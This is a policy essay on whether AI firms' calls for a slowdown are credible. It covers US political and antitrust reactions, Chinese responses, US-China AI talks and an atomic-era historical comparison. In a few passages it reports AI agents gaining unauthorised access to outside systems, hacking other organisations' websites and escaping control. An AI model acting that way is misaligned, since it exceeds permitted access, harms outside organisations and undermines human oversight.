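President Trump answered Amodei on 14 September. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said only China was happy about what he considered a conspiracy against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes him as saying that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that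 an emergency session to regulate AI would "lose the race to China", as The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reported.

On 13 September David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and the chair of his council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces much of his post. He thought slowing down was good business after the Hugging Face attack, since customers want predictable models and a developer might be liable if its model enabled a serious cyberattack. If the companies would slow down only in exchange for their preferred rules, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

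Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of this for some time. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in October 2025 accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

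Trump's objection that strong rules could bankrupt the AI companies is hard to reconcile with Sacks's objection that the rules would protect them from competitors. If Trump is right, a company that asks for strong rules is risking its own business, which is evidence that it really is afraid of AI. But if Sacks is right, even a company without that fear would have a reason to ask. Which objection holds probably differs from rule to rule.

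Audits are the best example for Sacks's argument. An audit costs a large company little relative to its revenue but could be a serious burden for a start-up, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) made this comparison and criticized Amodei for calling for audits in his September essay without mentioning product liability. Sacks wanted liability, rather than an approval process, to discipline the companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe has already chosen strict liability, under rules that take effect on 9 December.

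In his November essay, Amodei answered part of this complaint by saying that regulation and liability should work together. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, points out that its proposals on testing and capability thresholds come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model during training even without an imminent danger. Anthropic would be among the first companies to face that agency, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to burden start-ups. However, a limit that stops every company at the same threshold also protects the one that reached it first.

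Sacks made a more specific objection on 17 October to a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model at that threshold costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford this, so Sacks seems right that the threshold would eventually apply to companies far behind Anthropic.

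When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of harming start-ups, Amodei replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic supported, exempted smaller companies. The law's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic could answer Sacks's objection by asking Congress for a similar exemption.

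Amodei also replies more generally that he helped found Anthropic to reduce the risk from everyone's models, not just its own. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) quotes this passage from the November essay. Someone with that aim would naturally want rules that bind competitors, but so would someone who wanted to hold competitors back, so the request alone cannot settle the argument.

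Some of the criticism came from people who did not want less regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's fear was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions. He doubted that embedded evaluators could stay independent, because those on modest salaries would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He also argued that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring evaluators, which addresses Karpf's point about government authority better than his doubt about independence.

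Sacks was in effect describing a third type of company, one that wants limits mainly to hold back its competitors. In the two-type model, a company with reason to be honest with each government in private also has reason to be honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three types, private talk can convey information even when nothing said in public is credible. A willing company might then do better to speak to each government privately, although meeting Chinese officials in private would give its critics in Washington a new reason for suspicion.

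### The antitrust exemption

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could hold certain safety discussions. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes a shorter version: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

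His suspicion was reasonable, since an exemption would let the leading companies cooperate while regulation made it harder for others to enter the market. But a sincere company might need the same exemption. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown raises problems under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

This also complicates Sacks's advice to go ahead without asking for anything. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down unless it knows the other won't take advantage. The obvious solution is an agreement between the two. Sacks was also not entirely consistent. On 14 September he told CBS News that if Americans paused all development, the Chinese would "race ahead", according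 to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. If Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, as he says, a slowdown they choose would reduce the American lead as much as an equally long one imposed by Congress.

The companies disagreed about what they needed. Lehane said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. But Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

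Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered any leading developer a meeting. He alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about hacking threats but does not clearly let them agree on how fast to develop their products.

The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it would challenge it. Anthropic and OpenAI could submit one, and outsiders would learn more from its text than from further argument about the companies' motives. The text would show whether the two wanted permission to restrain only themselves or also companies that had not signed.

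### A voluntary accord and a new Congress

On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger of superintelligence a hoax, Trump signed an accord on it with six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding".

The following day an FTC official confirmed an investigation into AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so it was not a punishment for Amodei's essay. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) presented the investigation as a sudden turn, days after Trump had praised the industry's ability to police itself.

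Trump's insults seem to have done Anthropic little harm in September. The company had already lost its Pentagon work over a different dispute, and the White House still wanted its signature. Altman, who had backed the slowdown and written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", signed too. In the model's terms, the penalty for supporting a slowdown looks closer to 1 than to 5, at least for companies the government needs.

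The midterm elections in November may reduce it further. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. A new bipartisan caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, much as Anthropic does. Democrats also intend to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they will issue many subpoenas. Documents obtained that way could show what the companies said in private, which would be more useful to a foreign government than another essay.

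The Democrats are still well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, and many of them want tighter chip controls. A company can ask this Congress for audits and limits on its own models without much risk. Proposing that Washington relax the chip controls in return for a Chinese slowdown might be far riskier. No leading company has proposed this clearly enough for anyone to measure the political damage.

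### What investors could tell from the essays

ABC News reported that AI stocks slipped on the Monday after the September essay because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials. That suggests investors took the call at least somewhat seriously. Their reaction might be more informative than a politician's posts, because they lose money when they misjudge a company.

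The reaction to the second essay suggests the opposite, since Anthropic's shares rose that day, although index funds had to buy them. Parekh offers another reason for AI investors to be calm. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, which would have hurt chip makers directly. He now prefers to stop models that become dangerously capable without adequate safeguards, and companies could keep buying chips under that rule.

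The effect of a slowdown on investors also depends on which company they own shares in. Asianet Newsable noted before the listing that a slowdown could save Anthropic billions of dollars in training costs but give competitors time to catch up. A rise in Anthropic's share price would support Sacks only if investors thought the company would gain from rules its competitors found harder to meet. It could also mean that they expected the restrictions to be mild or welcomed lower spending.

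Anthropic also had to describe its risks to potential investors. Townhall relayed a CNBC report, published before the filing, that the company would list a backlash against AI among them. Companies list almost any risk they can think of because omitting one can expose them to lawsuits, so such a warning is weak evidence of what their executives believe. The training delay disclosed in the prospectus is better evidence because inventing one would be legally risky. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar distinction about company accounts, which both investors and the tax authority read. Reporting a higher profit is not cheap talk if it also raises the firm's tax bill.

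Karpf thought the listing itself counted against Amodei, because he would have delayed it if he were worried enough. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing until 2027, citing safety. OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Townhall, so by waiting it gave up money it could have used. But it may also have wanted to show investors better accounts first.

Now that Anthropic is listed, its quarterly results will show shareholders the effect of any further delay in releasing a model. If it holds back a finished model again and sales suffer, the share price will reflect what investors think of that restraint, without the influence of index funds that are required to buy.

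## How Beijing reads the companies

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's September essay two days after he published it. A reporter at the foreign ministry's regular briefing asked about the calls for slower AI development and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI.

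Guo named no company in this reply and did not say whether China would accept a slowdown. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026) reported that, in Chinese, he objected to the spreading of "threat narratives". That objection fits Amodei's comments on China better than his comments on pacing. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) stated that both presidents had rejected a slowdown, but its evidence for Xi's position was Guo's answer.

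Only some Chinese criticism represents Beijing's position, though foreign reports often treat all of it that way. A ministry's statement is official policy. A state newspaper works under the Communist Party's direction and may try out or exaggerate a position, but its commentary does not commit the government. Scholars speak for themselves, within the limits of what they can safely publish.

### What officials objected to

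KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported two other official responses from about the same time. A senior security official wrote an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The Commerce Ministry, responding to an advisory from the FBI and two other US agencies, dismissed American accusations of distillation as groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made the distillation complaint.

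As reported, all three responses addressed the lead message or American policies that follow from it. The officials did not discuss embedded evaluators or speed limits. They may have thought these proposals were insincere, but they also had little reason to answer a company's proposal that its own president was calling a hoax the same day.

### Global Times and the companies' conduct

Global Times, a state newspaper published under the Communist Party's People's Daily, went much further. Its editorial the day after the essay called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI, KPBS reported. It made its fullest argument on 18 September in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). The reporters reasoned that a company that truly believed in slowing down would act accordingly. They compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements with their actions, which is also where an analyst looking for costly signals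 would start.

| Fact cited | Inference drawn | Would a company that accepted limits do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing deals with Lambda ($35 billion), Nscale ($45 billion) and Amazon (over $100 billion), plus about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX | Anthropic is speeding up | Probably, though perhaps on a smaller scale |
| Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing, disclosed the day before the essay | Talk of safety could excuse slower revenue growth | Probably |
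| OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI is not slowing down | Possibly, if it trusted its safeguards |
| Amodei's support for chip controls and action against distillation | Safety is a cover for American dominance | Yes, if it wanted America to slow down alone; less likely if it wanted a deal with China |

The computing deals total more than $180 billion even without SpaceX, but buying chips is weak evidence of bad faith. The timing of the listing is weak evidence too. In July, Amodei had backed work on tools for slowing AI, and AI stocks slipped after his essay, so publishing the essay was a risky way to attract investors.

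The chip controls are the newspaper's best evidence. Anthropic has consistently asked for them, and they directly harm Chinese developers. This is good reason to think Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but not that its fear of AI is insincere, since someone who feared AI might be especially keen to keep it from a rival government.

The newspaper also left out contrary evidence. It wrote that OpenAI was not slowing down either, without mentioning that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training a month earlier. Including the pause would have made the article fairer but would not have changed its conclusion much, because the pause was only weak evidence that OpenAI would accept binding limits. Stronger evidence, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, came later.

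Three days earlier, a Global Times article had left out the US government's ban on Anthropic. Chinese specialists already knew about the ban. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), published in March by an institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, had discussed it.

The Global Times article put Anthropic's donations to Public First Action at $40 million and acknowledged that the group campaigned for AI safeguards as well as tighter chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom the newspaper often quotes, called this "fence-sitting" that used security to protect the company's commercial advantage. The article also treated Trump's dismissal of AI risks and Amodei's warning about them as parts of one American effort to contain China. An official who saw both support for limits and opposition to them as containment would learn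 nothing from the companies' conduct, because nothing they did could count against that theory.

State media were more willing to believe the companies about their own failures. Another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), repeated Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. The article questioned neither, perhaps because companies have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents.

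Global Times had a national interest in arguing that the American proposals would favour American companies, though it could still be right. The newspaper boasted that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and they cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Worldwide rules that let an inspector halt or withdraw a model would therefore be harder for them to follow than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

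### Scholars with other explanations

Many of the experts in these articles work at Chinese universities and institutes, but the newspaper chose which experts and remarks to quote. Even so, not all of them blamed the companies. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan, told Chen that Washington's fear of losing its lead was pushing safety and long-term risks aside.

In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng offered a very different explanation, comparing the American pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment, driven partly by fear that China might get there first. If he is right, American developers are more sincere than Global Times portrays them, but that would not make them better partners for a slowdown, because people who believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will decide the future have a strong reason to keep going. Coxon described his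 colleagues at Anthropic in similar terms.

Forlini also quoted a professor at the University of Hong Kong, who called Amodei's essay self-serving because it appeared as the gap between American and Chinese models was shrinking. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told her he thought Xi saw AI as a rare chance to change the balance of technological power and would not ask American permission to speed up or slow down. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models, but said the two governments had yet to agree on which models to test or how. Both could be right, because a government can want safety talks while refusing to let American companies decide how fast it develops AI.

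### Talks between non-officials

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. These were Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between non-officials from rival countries. American and Chinese officials reportedly knew about the meetings.

Private talks with Chinese developers are slightly better evidence of an American company's sincerity than a speech, because a company that only wanted good publicity would gain little from them. But the talks require little of a company, and it could attend mainly to learn what the Chinese developers were doing. The staff who go usually cannot promise that their employer will delay a model.

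Scientists from the two countries share some of the companies' fears. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio agreed in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Chinese experts therefore knew about the danger before Amodei and Altman proposed limits on much the same process in 2026.

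Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster CCTV, was more hopeful than Global Times had been in its early October 2026 post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The post's author had talked to a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and leading participants in Track 2 talks, and concluded that cooperation had become more likely over the previous few months. The author wrote that both sides were willing and that the question was how to proceed. This is some evidence that people with experience of the companies can make a better impression than a chief executive's essay. But Xi had visited Washington between the Global Times articles and this post, and the visit alone could explain the change in tone.

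### What China's ambassador told the Security Council

Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, with China's ambassador, Fu Cong, among the delegates. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

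Fu, the Chinese ambassador, was closer to the two American executives on international cooperation than their own government was. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted countries to "attach equal importance to development and security", The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulatory scheme and wanted the council to focus on sharing best practices.

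They had not necessarily persuaded Fu, since China had already warned when the council first discussed AI in 2023 that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Fu's reference to development also left China room to support safety rules while opposing restrictions on its access to technology. Pakistan made that objection more openly, warning that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July.

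### The September summit and the talks that followed

The two governments had begun to discuss AI a few days before the council met. On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed that they alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip controls. The Chinese Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

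At the White House on 24 September, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) cites China's official account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent AI's misuse and abuse. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Altman attended the dinner for Xi with Musk, Zuckerberg and other technology executives, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). After the visit, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the governments would set up an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, with the next round of talks in November.

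There was little public progress at first. On 8 October a foreign ministry spokeswoman would not say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

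Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was leading the safety talks with Beijing while his department was drafting new restrictions on China. To Beijing, the US government would have appeared to be seeking safety cooperation while competing with China, as the companies do.

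China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. However, Mint cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

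The meeting's main result on AI was about military use. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

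UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. In October, Yuyuan Tantian had listed the basic questions they would have to agree on: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident, and who the contact on each side would be.

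Three days before the scheduled round of talks, Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the companies' practices into the talks. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

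### Beijing has several audiences too

A Chinese official who privately believed Amodei would still have had reasons to criticise him in public. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Amodei was asking Washington to keep the controls, and praising his judgment would have given his request more weight.

China was also addressing developing countries. Its new AI organisation has 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Xi presented it as an answer to the "call of the Global South" and promised 5,000 training places over five years. Endorsing a slowdown designed by American companies would not fit well with China's offer to share the technology more widely.

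The multiple-audience problem also applies to Beijing. Guo would probably have called the passages on China fear-mongering whether or not Chinese leaders privately shared Amodei's fear of losing control of AI, so an American official can infer little from his reply about what those leaders believe. Xi's remarks about human control are also weak evidence, because they made China look responsible next to Trump and didn't require any Chinese developer to stop anything.

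Chinese regulation is better evidence, but its purpose is mixed. Developers in China must pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model. A government would want such reviews whether it worried about dangerous AI or wanted to control what chatbots say about politics. Hajdari adds that the rules do not cover changes made after release and that many Chinese companies lack the computing power for extensive safety training. Delaying a leading Chinese model for safety work and letting outsiders confirm the delay would give Washington much stronger evidence.

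### What moved the two governments

The companies' appeals do not seem to have led to the incident channel. American officials had said in May that they would explore regular contact with China on AI, and Bessent made his proposal three days before Amodei asked the Security Council for an alert system. Amodei's essay or private conversations may have influenced officials earlier, but the public dates offer little evidence of this.

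The companies' accidents probably mattered more than their proposals. The Straits Times pointed out that the danger of AI agents escaping control became prominent after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other organisations' websites. It quoted a researcher who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other, after a similar incident involving both countries, that it was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would help with that even if neither government trusted the companies.

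Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him freer to approve the talks. This supports part of Bessent's argument that the lead makes cooperation possible. But Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Beijing has responded more to Washington's actions than to the companies' statements. Its ministries formally opposed the chip rule and rejected the advisory on distillation, and Xi dealt directly with Trump on AI safety. When the companies called for a slowdown, the government responded briefly at a press briefing. Chinese officials seem to take the companies' call for a US lead as their real aim, mainly because American policy follows it. They appear to accept that the dangers of AI are real, but they discuss them with the US government rather than with the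 companies.

The companies could still contribute to those talks. If the two governments share methods for testing models before release, they will need expertise that the Treasury lacks but OpenAI and Anthropic have. With Washington's approval, either company could give Chinese evaluators a test for loss of control and a detailed account of how its own agents escaped. Chinese scientists could run the test on Chinese models and check whether it worked without first deciding why the company had offered it.

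## Weapons scientists who argued for arms control

Some of the physicists who built the American atomic bomb wanted their government to share control of it with the Soviet Union. Like the AI companies, they were asking a rival to trust people whose work had put America ahead. The Soviet government rejected the plan that grew out of their ideas as an attempt to preserve the American lead, much as Chinese critics now describe American safety proposals. In 1988, however, Soviet officials let American weapons scientists measure a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

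### Bohr's appeal for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He thought the Allies should discuss control of the bomb with the Soviet Union, then fighting on their side, before anyone used it. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quoted his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that a lasting menace to everyone's security might outweigh "any temporary advantage, however great". By March 1945 he wanted every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to be open to international control.

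Bohr put his case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. In September the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) also called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". But Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944) that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

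In *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (November 1945), Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, told Stalin that Bohr's belief in openness had given him grounds to send a team to Copenhagen. He reported that a physicist on the team had met Bohr twice under a pretext and asked him questions that Soviet bomb scientists had prepared. *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (Cold War International History Project, 1994) recounts a former Soviet intelligence officer's later allegation that Bohr had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. But Bohr's recorded answers contained little that the United States had not already published.

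Bohr's sincerity did not help him much with either side. Churchill and Roosevelt worried that he would leak secrets, while Beria hoped to get secrets from him. He also had no authority to offer Moscow anything, and full openness would have demanded much more of Stalin's government than of the American one.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago advised the government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a country that secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. The scientists suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

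The Franck Report also had an argument for officials who thought international control unlikely. It argued that the United States should then put off even a demonstration of the atomic bomb, because other countries would start building their own later and the American lead would grow. A larger lead would strengthen America's position in an arms race "or in any later attempt at international agreement". Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026.

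This was a sensible way to persuade officials who cared more about the American lead than about international control. But to a Soviet reader, even the scientists who favoured control would have seemed willing to help prolong the American monopoly. The scientists could ignore that problem because their report was secret, but Amodei can't ignore it because he publishes his essays.

Franck and colleagues correctly predicted that the American lead in nuclear weapons would be short. They thought other countries might overcome the head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

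Leo Szilard, a member of the Chicago group, followed the report with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 others signed on 17 July. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, considered circulating the petition there. According to the Nuclear Museum, he later said that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Truman apparently never saw the petition.

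### How Oppenheimer's plan became the Baruch Plan

Six months later Oppenheimer was helping to write American policy. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, to work out a position on international control. Acheson appointed a board of five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Besides Oppenheimer, the board included executives from General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Acheson and Lilienthal, 1946) also lists an executive from the chemical company Monsanto among the members. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes Oppenheimer as the report's main author.

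The consultants noted that every bomb needed uranium or thorium, and that the early stages of making fuel were the same for a power plant as for a weapon. They doubted that inspectors could reliably police national plants, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. The authority would also do research, because otherwise it might not recognise new dangers.

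If a country seized one of these plants, other countries would know at once. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) reports the consultants' estimate that the country would then need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat. The plan was a warning system, and it left open how other countries should respond.

In March, as Acheson's committee finished its work, Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position at the United Nations. Congress trusted Baruch. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch had assured the committee that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards.

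Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he brought his own advisers, several of them from finance. The consultants declined to stay on under him, partly to remain free to oppose him. One of his advisers, John Hancock, thought scientists were too inflexible for international politics.

Baruch then insisted that the plan include punishments for violators, and that no country be able to veto them in the UN Security Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this as unworkable, Wu reports, but Truman approved it. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal. The three positions differed as follows:

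| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mines and plants | An international authority owns them | An international authority owns or controls them | Countries keep them; controls come later |
| Punishment | Not addressed | Immediate, for listed violations | National laws, with international sanctions to follow |
| Veto | Not addressed | None over punishment | Kept |
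| American bombs | Production ends at an unspecified stage | Destroyed once controls are effective, with no date | Destroyed within three months of an agreement |

Baruch inherited the part of the plan that troubled Moscow most. Acheson's committee had already written in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the new authority began work. Most accounts nevertheless blame Baruch's changes for the plan's failure.

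### Why Moscow saw an attempt to keep the monopoly

Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to give up its own bomb project and let an international body take over its uranium mines. The United States would release its knowledge and hand over its plants in stages. It would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and nobody had said when. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, only the United States would have bombs.

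The Soviet Union would also lose its veto over punishments, which was its main protection against being outvoted. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. A majority might therefore order punishments that Moscow opposed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet side argued that the talks themselves could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others.

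On 29 October, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN General Assembly that the plan was a device for maintaining the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American conduct gave him some evidence. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, within weeks of Baruch's speech, and that same month Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says that Byrnes had treated the bomb as a trump card in meetings with Stalin and Molotov, and that Groves expected the Soviets to need another ten to twenty years to build one.

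However, a better American plan might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Molotov's criticism was reasonable, but it was also convenient for a government that had already decided to build a bomb. When Chinese officials dismiss American safety proposals as containment, their criticism could likewise be both reasonable and convenient.

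Scientists had a little influence even then. That autumn, a UN technical committee with a Soviet member reported that it had found no scientific reason to think control was impossible. But most of its information came from the United States, and the Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because that information was incomplete.

That month Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Soon afterwards Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. Skobeltsyn's advice probably helped change what Soviet diplomats said, but the bomb programme continued.

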